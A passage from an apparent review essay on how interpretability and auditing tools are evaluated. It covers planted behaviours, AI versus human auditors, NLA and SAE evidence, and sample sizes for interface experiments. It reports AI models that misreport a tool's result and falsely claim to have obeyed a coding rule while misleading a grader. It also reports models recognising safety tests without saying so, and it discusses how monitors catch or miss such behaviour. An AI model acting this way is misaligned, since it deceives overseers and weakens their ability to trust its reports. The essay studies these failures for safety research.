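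Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviours harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier result from Minder and colleagues, who did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant. They also trained on 40,000 documents, whereas the later study used at most 1,440 samples for each document-trained model. Heavier training may create a stronger constant bias, which mixing can reduce.

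Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between methods, since shuffling the order of the data had little effect. But the researchers shuffled the data only for the cake models, where most tools did poorly, so the scores had little room to change. Generating new submarine data for the same behaviour lowered the scores, and changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the easiest models to audit.

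Szablewski and colleagues did not rank the four tools against one another, and the tools' different scales make it hard to rank them from the results. The order of the training methods varied from tool to tool, but that doesn't prove that the best tool varies with the training method. Suppose tool A succeeds on 80% of models trained one way and 60% of those trained another way, while tool B succeeds on 30% and 50%. The easier group of models is different for each tool, but A is better on both groups. AuditBench provides more direct evidence that the ranking of tools can change, since its best prompting tool had a large lead only on document-trained models.

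The study's models have only about a billion parameters, its behaviours are harmless, and the integrated method changes just one stage of training. The researchers also didn't compare their models with one that had developed the same habit naturally. Even so, the study seriously weakens the premise that planted behaviours leave the same traces as natural ones. The same habit, at a similar strength, left very different traces depending on how the researchers planted it, so natural behaviours can't resemble all the planted ones. The method designed to be most realistic usually produced some of the hardest cases, so uplift measured on narrowly trained models is more likely to be too high than too low.

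### The need for a known answer

Defenders of planted behaviours can reply that only these behaviours come with a known answer. If a tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether it missed something. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic mostly hedges interpretability findings in its reports on new models, for much the same reason.

The reply is largely right about searching for unknown faults. Editing prompts, as CHIVE does, can establish the causes of some natural behaviours, but only if the cause is in the prompt and someone has already noticed the behaviour. To measure how often auditors overlook a fault, researchers have to know that it is there.

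But this shows only that planted behaviours are necessary, not that they resemble natural ones. It also gives no reason to prefer narrow training, because models trained by the integrated method and distilled models have known answers too. The integrated method takes about four hours on four high-end graphics processors per model, compared with about half an hour on one for ordinary planting. Distillation takes less compute than the integrated method because it avoids repeating the original training. With activation oracles, the investigator succeeded on 6.0% of attempts with distilled students of ordinary preference-trained teachers and 10.8% with integrated models, so distilled models can be at least as hard a test.

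Researchers can therefore test part of the assumption that results from planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. If a tool keeps its advantage across many training methods, including the hard ones, it is reasonable to expect some advantage on natural behaviours, but there is little reason to expect this if the tool works only after narrow training.

A tool's failure on an easy planted behaviour is usually strong evidence against it, but the test may have used the wrong inputs. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, and on general prompts only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the level expected from noise. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models did. An auditor would have learned almost nothing from the SAE unless they already suspected the subject and used prompts about it.

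### Simulated users compared with people

The inference from AI auditors to people has a longer history. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simulated user could predict which explanations would help people. They gave a small machine learning model, not a chatbot, the same information a human participant would get, trained it on examples with the right answers, and measured its accuracy on new ones.

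They compared it with people on three tasks. The human results for predicting a model's output come from Hase and Bansal's experiment. For the other two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 crowdworkers per condition. The data error was the false spike at age 38 from Kaur and colleagues' study.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
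| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether increasing one fact would raise the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Say whether the training data contained the error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated user correctly picked out the explanations that helped people most, which were LIME for judging the effect of a change and SHAP and GAM for finding the data error. The simulation was much less reliable for small differences. On the middle task, it did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though neither difference is clear. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into small gaps.

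The simulation also overestimated how well people would do. With LIME, it reached 92.9% on the middle task after four training examples, whereas people averaged 69.4% after 15 practice questions. Only some of them learned to use the scores.

This kind of simulated user measures how much useful information an explanation contains, not whether people can extract it. The researchers deliberately left out how the information is displayed, and the program receives a chart as a list of numbers.

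### Language models as participants

An AI auditor is more like a person than this simulated user is, because it reads instructions and forms its own hypotheses. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a study first done with people. Participants saw an app's judgement on whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe, with an explanation that gave either a cause ("because") or a counterfactual ("if this had been different"). They rated how helpful the explanation was, predicted the app's judgement on new cases, and said how confident they were.

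The best two models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. If each conclusion were a yes or no, guessing would match four or five. The models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Larger models weren't consistently better. The results depended on whether a model could see its earlier answers and whether the researchers averaged several runs. The original study might have been in the models' training data, which would make the match less impressive.

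*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of human users and cites this work as evidence that the models' results tend to agree with people's. One study with six matches out of nine is weak evidence for that, although *ConSim* also cautions that language models don't replace human studies.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations helped both groups. Among the language models, a weaker one gained about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15, because the stronger model already predicted many answers without help. A very capable AI auditor might therefore show no benefit from a tool that would help a person, at least where the auditor can get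 the same information from the transcript.

Other comparisons collect only opinions. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), language models rated 989 explanations of recommendations and 216 people rated a selection of them. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compares the judgements of language models with those of 38 people. Even perfect agreement would show only that language models and people rate the same explanations as plausible.

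No published study appears to have ranked the same auditing tools with both human and AI auditors. The nearest case is the model with the hidden reward objective. Both people and AI auditors investigated it, but there were too few human teams to rank the tools. It is therefore unknown whether the AuditBench ranking would hold for human auditors.

### What AI auditors and people do differently

The clearest reason to expect a somewhat different ranking for human auditors is that they can read much less than AI auditors. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the NLA descriptions that the agent could request for a single claim came to roughly 60,000 words, which would take a person about four hours to read at 250 words a minute. Tools that produce a lot of text, such as NLAs and prompting tools that return 100 replies at once, should therefore suit AI auditors better than people unless someone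 adds a good way to search or summarise the output.

Patience is harder to compare between AI and human auditors. An AI auditor can read the hundredth reply as readily as the first, but it may also stop early or never use a tool, as often happened in AuditBench. People get tired and skip explanations that take effort, but they can also work on a problem for much longer than the AuditBench auditors were allowed to, as the sandbagging team did.

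Visual perception matters for heatmaps, charts and attribution graphs. A person can see at a glance that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a photograph. Most AI auditors receive text or numbers instead, so their results can't show whether a display is easy to read. For example, a force plot confused people in Collaris and colleagues' study, but an AI auditor given only the SHAP scores would receive the same input whether people saw them in a force plot or a bar chart. Some models can read images, but not equally well. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested six models on seven explanation charts with known answers and chose the one that made the fewest errors.

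Prior knowledge can help an AI auditor do better than its tools alone would allow. It may have read about the kinds of behaviour that researchers often plant, or even about the particular auditing game. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a related problem, hyper-accuracy distortion, in which language models used to simulate psychology experiments give more accurate answers than people would. A human auditor may know less in general but more about the setting, such as which of a hospital's scanners adds a tag to its images.

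None of this matters if the real audit will also use an AI auditor, as many audits now do. But the results may still not apply to a different AI model. NLA descriptions seriously misled Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Claude Opus 4.8, so a developer who changes the model behind an auditor should retest the auditor's tools.

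## Suggesting a hypothesis and testing one

An auditor can use the same interface to come up with a hypothesis or to decide whether one is right. Suppose a model answers an English question in Russian, and an NLA's descriptions of its activations mention a Russian-speaking user. One auditor might search the training data for Russian-related examples because of this. Another might report that the model believed the user was Russian. If the descriptions are wrong, the first auditor has wasted some time, but the second has misinformed everyone who reads the report.

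### How much error each use can tolerate

A tool that suggests hypotheses can be wrong most of the time if its suggestions are cheap to check. Suppose it makes $n$ suggestions, which include the right one with probability $p$. If finding the cause is worth $V$ and each check costs $c$, checking the whole list is worthwhile when

$$pV > nc$$

Twenty checks of ten minutes each take a little over three hours, which is time worth spending for even a one-in-four chance of explaining a serious fault. If each check required retraining the model, the same list would be nearly useless.

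A tool that tests hypotheses has to give different results depending on whether the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule shows how much a result $E$ should change the odds of a hypothesis $H$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

In the prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues, NLA descriptions contained vague causal clues for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Seeing such a clue multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6. This raises a 50% chance to 61%, but a 5% chance to only 8%. An auditor could use clues this weak to choose what to check first, but not to reach a conclusion. Editing the prompt gave much stronger evidence. For example, renaming two parameters almost eliminated Gemma's coding error.

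NLA descriptions also contain false claims about the text a model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training continued. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and distrust the details.

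These rules come from claims about the text, which researchers can check against the text. They have nothing to check a claim about what the model was thinking against. Anthropic says this is why it trains NLAs to reconstruct activations accurately instead. But reconstruction is little help in judging a single claim. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to rely on.

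### Four behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then checking these with other methods. Four of their examples involve Claude Opus 4.6.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

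The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence because the hypothesis made a specific prediction that could have been wrong. Training a model without those examples would show whether they caused the language switching.

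The model also sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and that they outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's output.

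The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. This conclusion matters more for safety than the origin of the number, but it has weaker support because it depends on where certain words appear in the descriptions, and the graph is evidence only about where the number came from.

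In the poetry example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". An earlier study had shown that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans this rhyme before it starts the second line. The NLA's descriptions at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus 4.6 also plans the rhyme. To test this, the researchers steered the model with a description in which a mouse replaced the rabbit. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some replies were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

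Finally, the model sometimes kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations repeatedly produced 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised wrong answers to some maths problems during training, and they used the NLA to investigate. So in this case, and in effect in the poetry case, the hypothesis came before the NLA. Only the other two examples clearly show an NLA suggesting something new to its users.

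### What a successful edit can prove

One weakness of the poetry experiment is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of one token and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit added no word for an odd number, so it probably changed what the model represented about the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it did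 not seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

Both experiments added only the difference between two rebuilt activations to the original activation, so the result kept whatever the description missed. Replacing the original with an activation rebuilt from the edited description would lose that information, and the loss could explain any change in behaviour. The same precaution applies to SAEs, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies.

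Even a careful edit shows only that changing an activation can change the behaviour, not that the unedited model produces the behaviour that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model hadn't been using. Edits can also fail to reveal a feature that the model uses, because removing the feature may change nothing if another pathway can do the same job.

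### Guessing the cause without the tool

A tool that suggests hypotheses is worth using only if users wouldn't have thought of them anyway. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on the four behaviours above. They described each one without giving its cause, then asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times with each model. A third model judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the cause that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported.

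| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

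Overall, the first guess matched in 57 of 80 attempts, and one of the first three matched in 74. Someone investigating these behaviours could have had the right hypothesis within seconds, without training an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues think that a leading model could produce a roughly correct hypothesis for almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, auditors need help working out which guess is right more often than they need help coming up with guesses.

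The test is small, and some of its details favour the guessers. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the details they chose could have contained hints. They chose models trained before the NLA paper came out, but the earlier finding about rhymes in Haiku 3.5 could still have been in the training data. Published examples may also have simpler causes than most, because a simple cause is easier to confirm and explain. The NLA also gave its users some evidence that a list of guesses doesn't, such as signs of Russian before the word "vodka".

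Still, the result shifts the burden of proof to those who claim that NLA descriptions help. Finding the cause after reading the descriptions is evidence of uplift only if the researchers would have taken longer without them. For these four behaviours, the simple alternative to reading the descriptions was asking a chatbot.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can be valuable for generating hypotheses in two other situations. One is scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions. A chatbot can guess the cause of a behaviour only after someone has noticed it, and scanning might be how an auditor first does. For example, when Anthropic audited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, it found a transcript in which the model was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a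 grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

The other situation is searching for a behaviour that researchers planted, as in the auditing test where NLAs raised the success rate from under 3% to at least 12%. The auditor in that test had no description of the root problem to give to a chatbot.

But many audits don't need new hypotheses. Auditors already suspect that models may recognise tests or reason about their graders, so when a tool's output mentions a grader, they usually treat it as support for that suspicion. The tool then has to meet the stricter standard for testing a hypothesis.

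### Known and unknown concepts in sparse autoencoders

Researchers have had a similar argument about SAEs. An SAE finds features without anyone specifying what to look for, which is useful when nobody knows which concepts matter but may be no advantage when the concept is already known.

For a known concept, the usual simple method is to collect texts with and without it, then subtract the average activations:

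$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Users can then steer the model with this direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison in which researchers used such directions to control the language of a Llama model's replies. On a combined measure of correct language and relevance, directions computed from the original activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions computed from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but a user who only wants Spanish replies has no reason to start with the SAE.

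The choice of baseline also matters when SAE features are used to classify text. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, SAE features beat a simple classifier that used only the last token's activation. Much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared in another study, where the simple classifier used a better method to combine activations from all the tokens.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then reduced its work on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The team had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen information. The team concluded that when there is "a clear thing to study", it is better to build a dataset about it. It still considers SAEs powerful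 for discovery. Its examples include finding features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and finding signs of a hidden goal that researchers had planted.

Peng and colleagues (2025) also argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. This makes sense because the simple method requires labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. But SAEs won't necessarily help an auditor find what they need. In AuditBench, where the auditor didn't know what to look for, SAEs added little on average. Karvonen and colleagues' challenge also applies to the examples of successful discovery, since someone might have guessed the concept and tested for it directly.

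Even when an SAE suggests something, a feature's label is only a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label. The evidence is weak if the label fits a few texts chosen because they activate the feature, better if it predicts which new texts will activate the feature and which won't, and stronger still if it also distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Users of a feature page often have only weak evidence unless they enter their own texts.

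### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers most need a reliable test when they have no other way to find the answer, for example when a model may have recognised a safety evaluation without saying so. Researchers have long suspected that this happens, so suggesting it again is little help.

One way to test a hypothesis about a model's belief is to change the suspected belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues recount that misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them.

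If steering also disrupts the model in other ways, the 8% does not come entirely from removing awareness. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty. Steering with other vectors of the same strength would show how much misbehaviour the disruption causes by itself.

Another approach is to measure how often a model shows awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of the descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

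The low rate in ordinary sessions matters because the measure allows 50 chances for a false alarm in each transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

The researchers had no true answers to compare with these results, so they checked whether the measure changed when awareness should change. It was generally higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise.

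These checks show that the NLA responds to something related to tests, but they leave some doubt about what. The vector used to steer the model towards awareness came from a prompt saying that the model was being tested, so the NLA might have detected only the added concept. More realistic prompts also contain fewer signs of a benchmark for the NLA to detect. An activation can represent the idea of a test even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested, or doesn't act on that belief.

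Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the measure is suitable only for comparing evaluations or conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On an evaluation of whether a model will resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than was explicit in the model's replies, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from a reply of several thousand missed the relevant passage.

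A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question could prompt the model to work out something it hadn't noticed at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't show that the NLA is more accurate.

Even accurately detecting that a model is aware of being tested wouldn't show how that awareness affected its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how others will evaluate them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. An auditor who finds hidden awareness therefore can't assume that it explains good behaviour.

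### Proxy tasks and working monitors

Nanda and colleagues recommend proxy tasks because developers can't check the answers they care about most. A proxy task gives measurable results on today's models, and success on it should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to a goal they can't measure directly.

The DeepMind team regrets not doing this earlier with SAEs. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. It found versions that scored better, but could not tell what the lower error made possible. It learned more from trying SAEs on particular tasks. Nanda and colleagues also advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail.

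One of their suggested proxy tasks is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. This closely resembles the later test by Karvonen and colleagues, in which three activation tools gave no improvement. But a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to the explicit thought "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

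Developers are going ahead with interpretability work without waiting for better proxies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, where the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act.

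Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes more generally that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

A monitor can be too unreliable to settle a case and still be useful for finding cases to examine. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves hidden misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90% of these but also 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, so automatically punishing or blocking whatever it flagged would be a mistake. But a reviewer who read only flagged conversations would find misbehaviour about 90 times as often as one who picked conversations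 at random. The reviewer would still need other evidence to decide each case, such as logs of what the model did or the results of rerunning it with an edited prompt.

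## An experiment that can match interfaces to tasks

Results so far hint that different interfaces suit different tasks. For example, NLAs helped auditors trace a planted objective but did not help agents predict the effect of editing a prompt. However, these results come from separate experiments with different users, target models and scoring, any of which could explain the contrast. Showing that interface A suits one task and interface B another requires a single experiment that tests both interfaces on both tasks.

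### A claim about an interaction

Suppose users in such an experiment succeed this often:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 60% | 40% |
| Interface B | 40% | 60% |

If one team had tested only A on task 1 and another had tested only B on task 2, both would have reported 60%. Nobody could tell from those two results that swapping the interfaces would make users worse at both tasks.

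The claim that A suits task 1 and B suits task 2 is about an interaction, which means that the difference between the interfaces depends on the task. Its size is A's lead over B on task 1 minus A's lead over B on task 2:

$$I = (p_{A1}-p_{B1})-(p_{A2}-p_{B2}) = (60-40)-(40-60) = 40 \text{ points}$$

Matching interfaces to tasks helps only if A's lead changes sign between tasks, so researchers need to report the lead on each task as well as the interaction $I$. If A led by 45 points on task 1 and by 5 on task 2, $I$ would still be 40, but A would be the better choice for both. A change of sign also appears on every scale, whereas other interactions may depend on the scale used. If A raises success from 90% to 95% on an easy task and from 42% to 60% on a hard one, the gains are 5 and 18 points, but A roughly doubles the odds of success on both.

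Each task also needs a no-interface condition, because the baseline cancels out when the interaction is calculated. If users with no interface succeeded 65% of the time on both tasks, both interfaces would be harmful, but the interaction would still be 40 points.

As a shortcut, some researchers test A against B on each task separately and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose 30 of 50 people succeed with A on task 1 and 20 of 50 with B, while on task 2, 28 succeed with A and 21 with B. The first gap is significant at the 5% level and the second isn't. But the gaps are 20 and 14 points, and that 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives this mistake as one reason so many interaction studies seem to work.

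Education researchers have had the same problem with the idea that students learn better when teaching suits their "learning style". In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) argued that the key test was whether style and teaching method interact, and found that the core evidence was missing. They did not conclude that every version of the idea was false, since researchers had never tested many of them. Most advice about which interpretability interface to use for which job also lacks this kind of evidence, though it may still be right.

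Testing every combination of interface and task is practical when the tasks are short. In *Task-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations*, Saket, Endert and Demiralp (2017) had crowdworkers use tables and four kinds of chart for ten common data-analysis tasks, and found that each display's effectiveness varied with the task.

### Three thousand people for ten points

With $n$ people in each of the four cells, each making one attempt, the standard error of the interaction is

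$$SE(I) = \sqrt{\sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the example, every $p$ is 0.6 or 0.4, so $p(1-p)$ is always 0.24. With 50 people per cell, the standard error is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.24/50} = 0.139$, or about 14 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 40-point interaction runs from 13 to 67 points. The researchers could be fairly sure that the interaction exists, but they wouldn't know whether it is modest or very large.

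Forty points is a very large effect. Suppose instead that A leads by 5 points on task 1 and B by 5 on task 2, for an interaction of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the researchers need a standard error small enough that 10 points is 2.8 standard errors from zero. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% power.) The standard error must therefore be 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points, which gives

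$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.24}{(0.10/2.8)^2} \approx 750$$

That is 750 people per cell and 3,000 in all. Establishing each 5-point lead separately with 80% power would take about 1,500 people per cell.

A study that is too small can also badly exaggerate an effect. With 50 people per cell, a true interaction of 10 points would reach significance only about 11% of the time, and any significant estimate in the right direction would have to be at least 27 points. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives a similar example in which the significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

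Gelman estimates that detecting an interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting a main effect, which here would be A's average lead across both tasks. The interaction has twice the standard error, and he assumes it is half as large as the main effect. Its ratio to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the main effect's, so detecting it takes 4² times as many people. The factor doesn't apply to a full reversal like the one in the table, where A's average lead is zero and there is no main effect to detect.

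Psychologists often run studies that are too small to detect interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) examined 159 recent studies from influential journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of a typical size. Explanation studies with 20 people per group are unlikely to have more power.

### Repeated trials and AI participants

One recent study paid $12 per person for a session of about an hour. At that rate, 3,000 people would cost $36,000. That might be affordable for short questions, but nobody could recruit 3,000 experts to audit language models. Researchers therefore have strong reasons to collect many trials from each person or to use AI participants.

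Repeated trials help less than their number suggests, because one person's attempts resemble one another. If $k$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the number of people needed per cell is

$$n_{\text{people}} = n \cdot \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

If each person completes 20 trials and the correlation is 0.1, the experiment needs about 109 people per cell instead of 750, or roughly 440 in all. Someone who ignored the correlation would recruit only 38 per cell and report confidence intervals that were much too narrow.

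An experiment needs even fewer participants if each person uses both interfaces, because a generally skilled person scores higher with both and the skill cancels out of the difference. In simulations, Sommet and colleagues found that letting each person experience some of the conditions, instead of only one, increased statistical power by 75% without extra participants. But a person can make 20 predictions in an hour and can't do 20 audits, so the reduction is smallest for audits, which take the longest.

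AI participants can complete thousands of trials overnight. But more runs of one AI model only give a more precise estimate for that model, and its ranking of interfaces may not hold for people. The number of test cases can also limit precision more than the number of trials does. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,730 judgements about forecasts of a household's electricity use, but all of them came from two language models and concerned 60 test weeks. To account for this, its statistical model treats judgements about the same week as related.

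### Placebo explanations

Researchers can check whether a gain comes from an explanation's content by giving some users a placebo that looks like the real explanation but carries no useful information. Such controls are rare in research on how people use computers. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports a literature search that found only four studies comparing a sham system with a working one.

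In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice problems, one group saw a real explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group saw a placebo, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person in the long run. A third saw only the correct age. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

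| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| Real | 2.52 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

People who had seen real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group. Their advantage over the group with no explanation was less certain, since it was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their errors (p = .07). The real-explanation and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided the explanations. Researchers could not have used a satisfaction survey to tell useful explanations from empty ones, so they should score satisfaction separately from performance.

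The choice of placebo matters because an explanation written for a different case can mislead participants, and a real explanation might then beat it without being any help. Lukassen and colleagues used this kind of placebo. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and they found that the mere presence of text raised confidence. Shymanski and colleagues avoided the risk of misleading participants by using a placebo that restated facts the participants already had. Researchers can also include a group with no interface to check whether the placebo did harm.

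### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two tools for teaching people how language models write text. The first, PatchLens, shows the output of a logit lens as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Users can copy an activation from one prompt to another by dragging a cell between their grids. Dragging a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to one about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The second, Transformer Explainer, is an interactive diagram of the components of GPT-2, a small language model.

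Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI each used one tool, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a lead of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to a lead of 0.34 for PatchLens, so the comparison is inconclusive. The study could reliably detect only a gap of 2.20 questions or more. Detecting a true gap of 1.22, the difference observed here, would take about 200 people.

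The wording of one question favoured Transformer Explainer. It asked what changes inside a model when a prompt includes three labelled examples. The correct answer mentions that the model's weights stay the same, but the PatchLens tutorial never uses the word "weights", so someone could have understood the idea and still not recognised the answer. This question accounted for a quarter of the gap. Lincroft and colleagues discovered the problem after the study, kept the question in their main analysis and also reported the result without it. Checking every question against both tools beforehand would have been better.

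PatchLens looked much better by another measure. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 for Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. But the PatchLens tutorial may explain the difference, because it suggested prompts for users to try on their own. PatchLens users also had to run a prompt to see anything, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already loaded. To compare the tools themselves, the researchers would have had to give both groups equivalent guidance and practice.

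PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8) and rated their own understanding slightly higher, although they answered fewer questions correctly. By chance, the Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in AI. Everyone used one of the two tools, so the study can't show that either taught people anything.

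### Curves against heatmaps

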